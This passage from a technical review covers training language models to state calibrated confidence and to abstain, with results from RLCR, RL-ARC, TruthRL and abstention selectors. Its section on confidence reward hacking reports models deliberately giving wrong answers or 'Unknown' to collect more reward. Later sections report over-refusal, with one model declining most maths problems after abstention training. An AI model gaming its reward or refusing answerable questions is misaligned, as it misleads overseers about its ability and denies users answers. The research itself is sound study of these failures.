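Suppose a missed bug would take 60 minutes to fix later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 10 more. A comment with probability p of being correct then saves an average of 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) minutes, which is positive when p is above about 0.21. If the problem is a typo that would take only 4 minutes to fix later, even a comment that is certain to be correct isn't worth making. A reviewer tuned this way leaves out some errors it could have reported, so judging it by its comments underestimates what it can detect. For checks used during training, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

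OpenAI published the reviewer's precision and recall as a curve but did not state either rate in the text. The closest figure it gives is 52.7%, the share of the reviewer's comments that lead developers to change their code. This is only a rough guide to precision, because developers may ignore correct comments or act on mistaken ones. Giving a reviewer better evidence can improve precision and recall at once. When Trębacz and colleagues let a GPT-5 reviewer read the whole codebase and run programs, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

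### Whether a critic helps the author notice its errors

CTRL, Critique-RL and RefCritic train the critic while keeping the generator fixed, so the generator's ability to detect its own errors doesn't change. Suppose a generator detects 20 of its 100 errors by itself, and a critic catches 60, including 15 of those 20. Together they catch 65. If the generator receives the critique before reporting its errors, and accepts the valid points, it could honestly report up to 65. If only the user receives the critique, the user learns of more errors, but the generator still detects only 20. A generator that receives the critique also receives the critic's false alarms, which it must be able to reject.

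Comparisons between separate critics and self-critique usually favour the separate critic, but training may explain much of the difference. Tang and colleagues used the R1-trained RefCritic to filter answers from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. With 32 answers to each AIME 2025 problem, this raised majority-vote accuracy by 1.5 points, 1.1 points more than when QwQ filtered its own answers. But QwQ had no special training as a critic. Xi and colleagues found that 85.2% of their critic's verdicts on MATH were right, compared with 72.5% for a SCoRe model. SCoRe doesn't reward verdicts, so the difference could come from the reward, the second model or both. PAG trained a single model to detect errors well by rewarding its verdicts, so a separate critic isn't necessary. *Critique-Coder* (2025) applies the same idea to programming by rewarding the coding model for judging solutions correctly.

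Codex also uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so its reviews of its own code can be compared with its reviews of human-written code. Developers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex and after 53% of its comments on human-written changes. The reviewer also found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced the computation per review, the reviewer's performance fell faster on model-written code.

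These results could mean that a model has more trouble finding its own errors, or that the bugs in Codex's code are harder to find. The test includes only bugs that an earlier reviewer found and a person confirmed, so it leaves out any that the earlier reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. They didn't test whether Codex uses its reviewing skill on its own work before reporting that a task is done.

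## RLCR: rewarding accurate confidence

A verdict of "right" or "wrong" can't express partial doubt. DeepSeek's reward for self-assessed proofs had this weakness. A model that suspected a flaw but couldn't locate it could earn a higher reward by claiming that its proof was perfect. A model can instead state its confidence as a number, and training can reward it for the number's accuracy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to report its confidence accurately. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore never scores lower on average than admitting ignorance. A guess also gets the same score whether the model presents it as a hunch or a certainty, so training does not discourage overconfidence.

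Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a penalty that dates from a 1950 article on checking weather forecasts. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer given with the same confidence earns −0.81.

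### Why honest confidence earns the most

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

expected reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, and it lowers the reward otherwise. If p is 0.7, saying 70% earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40. If the suspect proof has a 40% chance of being right, saying so earns 0.16 on average and claiming certainty earns −0.20, so the model benefits from admitting its doubt even if it can't find the flaw.

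A penalty is called a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Some natural-looking penalties, such as the absolute difference between q and c, are not proper. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty would be 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the model would minimize its expected penalty by stating 100% confidence.

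When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p². This increases with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. This incentive depends on the first term of the reward, which gives 1 for a right answer. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with 0% accuracy.

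### How the reward treats calibration and discrimination

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, but not equally. The table includes the invented models from the first section, each of which gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a new one that always claims certainty.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on everything | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
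| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 80% on 50 answers (40 right), 40% on the other 50 (20 right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 90% on every right answer, 80% on every wrong one | 0.38 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

A model that starts out giving 100% confidence can raise its reward from 0.20 to 0.36 by learning its overall success rate, without learning which answers are wrong. Learning to tell its stronger answers from its weaker ones, as in the third row, adds only another 0.04. The perfect detector in the bottom row earns less than the model that gives 60% confidence every time, because its confidence scores are badly scaled. A large improvement in the Brier score therefore doesn't show that a model has become much better at detecting errors.

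### Why a logarithmic penalty can backfire

Another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, penalizes a right answer by −ln q and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q). With the same bonus of 1 for being right, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). A coin-flip answer with an honest confidence of 50% then earns

0.5 × (1 + ln 0.5) + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns ln 1 = 0, which is better than what the coin-flip answer earns. Under RLCR, the coin-flip answer earns 0.25 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

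Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this problem. At every confidence q, the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the extra penalty that a right answer receives compared with a wrong one. For the Brier score, the extra penalty is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

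They showed the difference on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. With the logarithmic score, it soon learned to answer "−1" with zero confidence nearly every time. With the Brier score, it made real predictions, 34.4% of which were right, and had an ECE of 0.02.

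### Results on HotpotQA

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with only one, and a third with neither.

The table shows results on 1,000 new HotpotQA questions, all with both relevant paragraphs present, and average results on six other question sets not used in training. "Ordinary RL" is the same model trained only to give right answers. The classifier is a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right.

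| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RL, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary RL, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
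| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little or no loss of accuracy. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, but RLCR may not have made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on this test. The ordinary model had not been trained to state its confidence, and it put nearly all of its stated confidences between 90% and 100%, so they could hardly rank its answers. But it did have some information about which answers were wrong, because the average probability it gave to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72. The margins of error on 0.72 and 0.69 overlap. RLCR did clearly teach the model to express this kind of information as a number that a user can read.

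The Brier scores point the same way. The score fell from 0.37 with ordinary RL to 0.21 with RLCR. A model with RLCR's accuracy that said 62% every time would score 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24, so learning the overall success rate could account for more than four fifths of the improvement. (The RLCR model didn't actually do this. Its confidences covered the full range and tracked its accuracy closely.)

In another version, Damani and colleagues started from the ordinary RL model and applied the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53. A model can therefore become well calibrated through this kind of training yet learn very little about which of its answers are wrong.

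The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Noticing missing evidence

Many training questions lacked a relevant paragraph, so the model could earn part of its reward by noticing that the evidence was missing. In one example, it had to give the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas from eight paragraphs about films, none of which mentioned it. It guessed "French" with 40% confidence and noted that the text did not directly state his nationality. The expected answer was "Lithuanian-born French". The ordinary model answered "American".

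On 500 new questions with paragraphs removed as in training, RLCR's AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary model's answer probability. The separate classifier did about as well as RLCR, at 0.77. RLCR's gain in discrimination is useful, but recognizing that a page doesn't contain the answer is much easier than finding a mistake in an argument that seems complete. Missing paragraphs can't explain the AUROC of 0.69 on the main HotpotQA test, where both paragraphs were always present.

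The gains in discrimination on that test were also smaller for other models. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Qwen3-8B. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

### Other kinds of question

The better evidence for RLCR comes from the six other sets of questions, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for answer probability. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge without supporting text, RLCR scored 0.73 and answer probability 0.50. But answer probability did better than RLCR on MATH-500 (0.79 compared with 0.72) and GSM8K (0.78 compared with 0.74). On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, RLCR scored only 0.55.

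The RLCR model's confidence was less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, only 12.1% of its answers were right and its ECE was 0.34. When asked who won a certain oceanography award in 2018, it gave a wrong name, said the person wasn't well known in the field, and reported a confidence of 25%. The ordinary model also gave a wrong name, but with a confidence of 100%. On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model got 91.3% of the answers right, but its ECE was 0.30. The ordinary model's ECE was only 0.09, because it was always nearly certain and the test was easy.

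Confidence could also be inconsistent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question on unfamiliar tasks, the confidences of the different answers often summed to more than 100%, even though only one could be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to models that list several answers at once, each with its own confidence. In one example, a model listed tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. On a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, lists of three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a single-answer RLCR model. But the first answer on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

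### Results in mathematics

Damani and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers from Big-Math, a large dataset. Here the model had to judge a solution without missing passages as a clue. The table gives one average over Big-Math, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and another over five datasets with other kinds of question.

| Source of confidence | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC | Maths: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
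|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, stated | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary RL, separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after imitation | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.24 → 0.18 |

In the bottom-right cell, the ECE is 0.18, and 0.24 is the Brier score.

Calibration improved here with almost no loss of accuracy. Discrimination improved too, since the ordinary model's answer probability had an AUROC of only 0.52. But plain RLCR was well behind the separate classifier on maths, and its written analyses tended to be generic. In one problem, the model had to count the different films watched by five friends, who had seen some of them together. It failed to subtract the overlaps within two smaller groups and answered 71 instead of 63. Its analysis missed this mistake and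 gave the wording of the problem as the reason for doubt, with a confidence of 60%. The doubt was justified, but a report based on that analysis would have directed the user to the wording instead of the counting error.

To get more specific analyses, Damani and colleagues first had the model imitate 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 examined the untrained model's solutions step by step. After RLCR training, this model reached an AUROC of 0.78, the same as the classifier. But on other kinds of question, its accuracy fell to 43.8%, and it often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8% but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62.

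A model can get a high AUROC over many questions by giving low confidence to every hard problem, so the score doesn't separate detecting errors from estimating difficulty. Two results suggest that RLCR's confidence also depends on the particular answer. The confidence varied more between different solutions to the same problem than between repeated analyses of one solution. And when the HotpotQA-trained model answered each question several times, weighting the votes by confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. If every answer to a question received the same confidence, the two methods would give the same result.

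### Confidence reward hacking

Confidence reward hacking means answering wrongly on purpose, or declining to answer where that counts as wrong, to earn more reward for accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues looked for it on HotpotQA by replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score. Accuracy fell from 62.1% to 59.5% but did not collapse as it had on the artificial task.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find it on real datasets. They also give a simple test for any reward under which honest confidence is best. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just passes, since both earn 0. Doubling the weight of the Brier score fails, because a right answer with zero confidence then earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. With honest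 confidence p, the average reward under the doubled version is p × (2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The corresponding threshold for the logarithmic reward is about 0.65.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward. The table gives its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random, and on the easiest third of the difficulty levels in DeepMath, a set of hard maths problems.

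| Reward | Deliberately wrong answers pay when p is | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Doubled Brier score | below 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic | below about 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, the model lost 16% of its right answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and 54% on the hard ones. We would expect this pattern if the model gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. This selective hacking could be hard to spot, because overall accuracy may still rise during training while the model gives up on the hardest questions.

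Models didn't hack the reward in every setting where the theory allows it. On hard Big-Math problems, most answers had less than a 50% chance of being right, yet accuracy was 31.9% with the doubled Brier score and 32.3% with the reward for right answers only. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model discovers the loophole. They also found that reducing the weight of the logarithmic reward to about 0.19 and keeping confidence away from 0 and 1 can make it safe in practice. With the reduced weight, accuracy matched that of the reward for right answers only.

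Passing the test doesn't guarantee good accuracy. One reward that passes it penalizes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, and the model trained with it got only 33.1% of easy DeepMath problems right, 20 points below the model rewarded only for right answers. Rewards of this type did tend to make models less overconfident, as intended. But lowering every confidence by the same amount would produce more warnings without improving the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

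### RL-ARC

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, describe a method of the same name that asks the model for two numbers, its confidence in its answer (q) and its confidence in its reasoning (r). The reward is RLCR's, minus an extra penalty:

- if the answer is right, 0.4 × (q − r)²
- if the answer is wrong, 0.15 × r²

The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when the model doubts the reasoning behind it. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Lee and Lee trained models on Big-Math and tested them on six sets of maths problems and six sets of other questions.

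| Model and test | RLCR: accuracy | RLCR: AUROC | RLCR: ECE | RL-ARC: accuracy | RL-ARC: AUROC | RL-ARC: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 54.8% | 0.58 | 0.22 | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other questions | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other questions | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

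Discrimination improved for Qwen3-8B, especially on maths, but hardly at all for Qwen2.5-7B. On maths, a separate confidence estimator added to the ordinary RL model did as well as RL-ARC for Qwen3-8B (AUROC 0.83) and better for Qwen2.5-7B (0.72). The estimator did much worse on other questions, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.51.

Lee and Lee's results for RLCR partly matched those of Damani and colleagues. On Big-Math, Lee and Lee's RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03, at least as good as the 0.05 that Damani and colleagues reported, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.59 compared with 0.73. On GSM8K, the two groups' AUROCs were close, at 0.64 and 0.63. The training runs differed in several ways, including the number of problems and the number of answers sampled for each, so the cause of the AUROC difference on Big-Math is unclear.

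Part of RL-ARC's better calibration on unfamiliar questions may come from stating lower confidence on all answers. With the extra penalties, honest confidence no longer quite maximizes the reward. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the reward is highest when the model states about 47% confidence in the answer and 34% in the reasoning. Lowering confidence this way helps when a model tends to be overconfident, even if it can't tell which answers are wrong.

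Lee and Lee tested how much the match between confidences and answers mattered by randomly shuffling RL-ARC's confidences among its answers. Shuffling keeps the distribution of confidences but removes any information about which answers are wrong. On the unfamiliar questions, ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly better than RLCR's 0.20 and far better than ordinary RL's 0.50. Lee and Lee point out that the unshuffled confidences did better, so the distribution alone doesn't explain the whole gain. But it explains most of the gain over ordinary RL, even though a user who relied on the shuffled confidences to find errors would do no better than chance.

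## Training models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong

A model trained with RLCR states its confidence and leaves the user to decide whether to use an answer with, for example, 40% confidence. Abstention training shifts that decision to the model by teaching it to respond "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong. A model that abstains can be detecting a likely error and disclosing it to the user, but it can also abstain often without distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones.

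### The stated-threshold rule

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

They blame such guesses partly on how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, like the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer who tunes a model to do well on those benchmarks is therefore training it to guess.

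Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is zero when p = t and positive when p is higher, so the model gains by answering only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, although the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. With t = 0.5, the penalty is 1, and the same answer has an expected score of 0.4.

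The question has to state the threshold because it determines whether the model should answer or abstain. Without a stated penalty, a model that often abstains would do best under harsh grading but would lose to one that answers more readily under lenient grading. When the penalty is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues proposed the rule for tests, but a developer can also use it as a training reward.

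### A reward with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the stated-threshold rule with t fixed at 0.5. They trained small Llama and Qwen models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied search results in some runs.

Training used GRPO, which compares each reply's reward with the average for the same question, so the effect of an abstention's reward of 0 depends on the other replies. Suppose a model gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". The average reward is −3/8, so the abstention is better than average and training makes it more likely. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +3/8, and training makes the abstention less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions that it gets wrong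 more often than right.

To test the effect of the middle reward value, Wei and colleagues also trained a version that gave abstentions −1, the same as wrong answers. With search results, the Llama model trained this way answered nearly every CRAG question, getting 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. The model trained with three reward values got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on 24.0%. Per 1,000 questions, it made 238 more abstentions, 201 fewer errors and 37 fewer right answers. Abstaining on 238 questions at random would have removed about 94 errors and 144 right answers, so the model chose fairly well when to abstain.

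### Why coverage has to be equal

The number of errors alone is a poor measure of how well a model chooses when to abstain. A model that gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong can halve its errors by abstaining on every second question, regardless of how likely it is to be wrong. Wei and colleagues show a milder form of this problem in tests where they varied the reward for abstaining. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a for abstaining, and p is the probability of being correct, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a)/2.

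| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if p is above | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 84.6% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 31.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 76.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 25.5% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 66.3% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 23.8% |

The model in the bottom row makes the fewest errors. Its error rate is 3.6 points lower than that of the model in the middle row, but its rate of right answers is also 6.1 points lower. It may be no better at recognizing its errors, and only require more confidence before it answers.

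Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Random abstention lowers coverage without changing the error rate, which is the share of answers that are wrong. But if a model drops its least confident answers first, and its confidence is even slightly informative, the error rate tends to fall as coverage falls. A fair test of which method better chooses what to answer therefore compares error rates at the same coverage.

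### A trained policy against a trained selector

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer short factual questions from memory, with its extended reasoning switched off. Their reward is the stated-threshold rule multiplied by 1 − t, where t is the threshold. A right answer therefore earns 1 − t and a wrong one earns −t. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − t.

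In the first approach, reinforcement learning trained the model itself to give an answer or write "IDK" (for "I don't know"), with the threshold stated in the prompt. Terven and colleagues call the result a policy. They trained four versions on 504 questions from TriviaQA, with eight replies to each question at a time. One version saw each question with a single threshold, another saw it with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and a third saw all three thresholds but always received the reward for 0.75. (The fourth, which compared replies in smaller groups, did much the same as the first.)

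The second approach leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a selector to decide which of its answers to show:

1. The original model writes four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and a program marks them right or wrong.
2. A copy of the model with a small set of added weights reads each question and answer, and learns to predict "True" or "False". Its raw score, z, is the difference between the scores it gives to those two words.
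3. On 500 other questions, a calibration step finds the α and β that best turn z into a probability of being right, σ(αz + β), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1.
4. The system shows an answer only if this probability exceeds the stated threshold. Otherwise it returns "IDK".

For comparison, a filter applied the last two steps to the original model's P(True), the measure that Kadavath and colleagues introduced. The table gives averages over two thresholds that the policies were not trained on, 0.65 and 0.85. Results for trained systems are also averaged over three training runs. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions, not used in training or calibration.

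| System | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: answers wrong | TriviaQA: average score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: answers wrong | NQ-Open: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Policy, one threshold per question | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −0.036 |
| Policy, three thresholds per question | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
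| Policy, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Filter on untrained P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The first policy and the selector both answered about 31% of the TriviaQA questions, but 25.7% of the policy's answers were wrong, compared with 14.5% of the selector's. Per 1,000 questions, the policy made about 80 errors and the selector about 45. The selector also had a lower error rate than the filter when both chose among the same answers. At a threshold of 0.65, the filter showed 40.2% of the answers, of which 23.0% were wrong, and the selector showed about 41%, of which 16.2% were wrong.

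At a threshold of 0.60, three systems each answered about 46% of a smaller panel of 200 questions. The fixed-penalty policy got 32.4% of its answers wrong, the filter 22.6% and the selector 16.1%. So the fixed-penalty policy, which was trained with reinforcement learning, was worse at choosing which questions to answer than a filter that used only the untrained model's own judgement.

The selector's advantage is that it separates correct answers from incorrect ones more reliably. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for untrained P(True). When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labelled answers only to rescale the P(True) scores, the filter didn't improve. The selector is the same underlying model judging its own answers, so training made the model better at detecting its own errors, though only with the added weights switched on.

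The difference may arise because the policy has to choose between "IDK" and the first word of an answer before it has written an answer to examine. This is closer to estimating a question's difficulty than to detecting an error. The comparison also favours the selector, which was trained on four times as many questions. The policies varied so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues could not establish which version was best.

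The stated threshold also had little effect on the policies. On the 200-question panel, raising it from 0.60 to 0.95 reduced the three-threshold policy's coverage only from 29.8% to 24.5%, while the selector's fell from 45.7% to 1.3%. The policy had become more cautious in general but hadn't learned to adjust its caution to the stated penalty. The reward may be partly responsible. At a threshold of 0.6, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. At 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9, so the difference is 1 in both cases. Since training only compares replies with one another, the threshold has no effect unless at least one reply is an abstention.

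Automatic grading overstates all the error rates in this experiment. A program marked an answer wrong if it didn't match a listed answer. In a review of 150 replies, a person working with ChatGPT judged that 40 of the replies marked wrong were right. Correcting these labels barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA, but the review didn't cover most replies.

### New subjects and over-refusal

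The selector's better ranking carried over to NQ-Open, where its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.65 for untrained P(True). But its probabilities were too high on this unfamiliar dataset, so it showed too many answers. At a threshold of 0.65, only 54.3% of the answers it showed were right, which gave it a lower score than a system that always abstains. With the corrected labels, its average score was −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering was better than abstaining.

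TruthRL generalized better to other factual questions. On NaturalQuestions (the source of NQ-Open) without search results, the untrained Llama model got 43.9% right and 49.2% wrong. After training on CRAG, it got 43.8% right and 30.9% wrong, so it avoided more than a third of its errors while giving almost as many right answers. On HotpotQA, the trained model answered 52.1% of the questions and got 36.3% of those answers wrong. A model trained with R-Tuning, an older method, answered about as many (49.9%) but got 53.5% of those answers wrong. The Qwen model did less well, still giving slightly more wrong answers than right ones on NaturalQuestions without search results.

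R-Tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model answered each training question 256 times, and if every answer was wrong, "I don't know" became the answer it was trained to give. These labels describe what the model knew before training, and they don't change as it learns. Wei and colleagues suspect that this is why using the labels in TruthRL's reward slightly lowered its results.

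Models trained to abstain can also over-refuse, declining questions they could have answered. The Llama model got 83.0% of GSM8K's school maths problems right before further training. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems and got 2.4% right, so most of the answers it did give were wrong. The training may also have damaged its arithmetic, because fine-tuning on factual answers without any abstentions cut its accuracy to 16.3%. When trained with TruthRL on the same factual questions instead, the model abstained on 2.7% of the maths problems and got 84.6% right.

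### Whether the signal is missing or unused

A model may fail to abstain because it has no internal signal of which questions it will get wrong, or because it has such a signal and doesn't act on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, argue for the second. They tested ten open models on questions that had an answer and questions that had none, for example because someone had removed a necessary document. Just before each reply, they compared the model's highest score for a word that would begin an answer with its highest score for a word that would begin an abstention. The difference between these scores separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.81. Yet the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

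To find which parts of a model produce this preference, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. The circuit consisted of the components whose gates stayed open or closed despite pressure to move the other way, typically about 5% of the model. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, whose effect is often too weak to reverse the preference.

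They then trained a small separate network to decide from the circuit's activity whether to abstain. Its average AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the models' own preference on the same test questions. The models wrongly abstained on 32.0% of the answerable questions, and the network on 12.7%. Without retraining, the network also made better decisions than the models' own preference on two new sets of questions. The models therefore contained information that they didn't use when deciding whether to abstain. But their errors can't be explained simply by a tendency to answer overriding a tendency to abstain, since they also abstained far too often.

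That experiment covers only questions with no available answer. The evidence is more mixed for wrong answers to answerable questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option factual questions, first without and then with a fifth option to abstain. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option in the first round, adjusted for calibration. For GPT-4o, this confidence predicted abstention in the second round far better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

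GPT-4o seems to have used its confidence poorly when choosing which questions to answer. When allowed to abstain, it answered 43.4% of the questions and got 69.1% of those right, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence on similar questions, so if it had answered only the 43.4% on which it was most confident, roughly nine in ten of its answers should have been right. The prompt may have contributed by falsely warning that some questions had no correct option.

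In Gemma 3 27B, the signal was weak. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.62, and a probe of its internal state did no better, at 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues also changed this internal state directly. They averaged it separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model answered new questions. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. This supports their claim that confidence drives abstention. However, they had chosen the trials partly by how likely the model was to abstain, so the change may have acted on the tendency to abstain as well as on confidence.

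Under the same intervention, Gemma's abstentions depended little on which answers were wrong. As coverage rose from 33.5%, when Gemma was most cautious, to 93%, the share of answers that were right fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers were therefore right about 51% of the time. Teaching this model to act on its confidence would help little unless training also made that confidence more informative, as it did for the Qwen selector.

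## Terminal agents that check their own work

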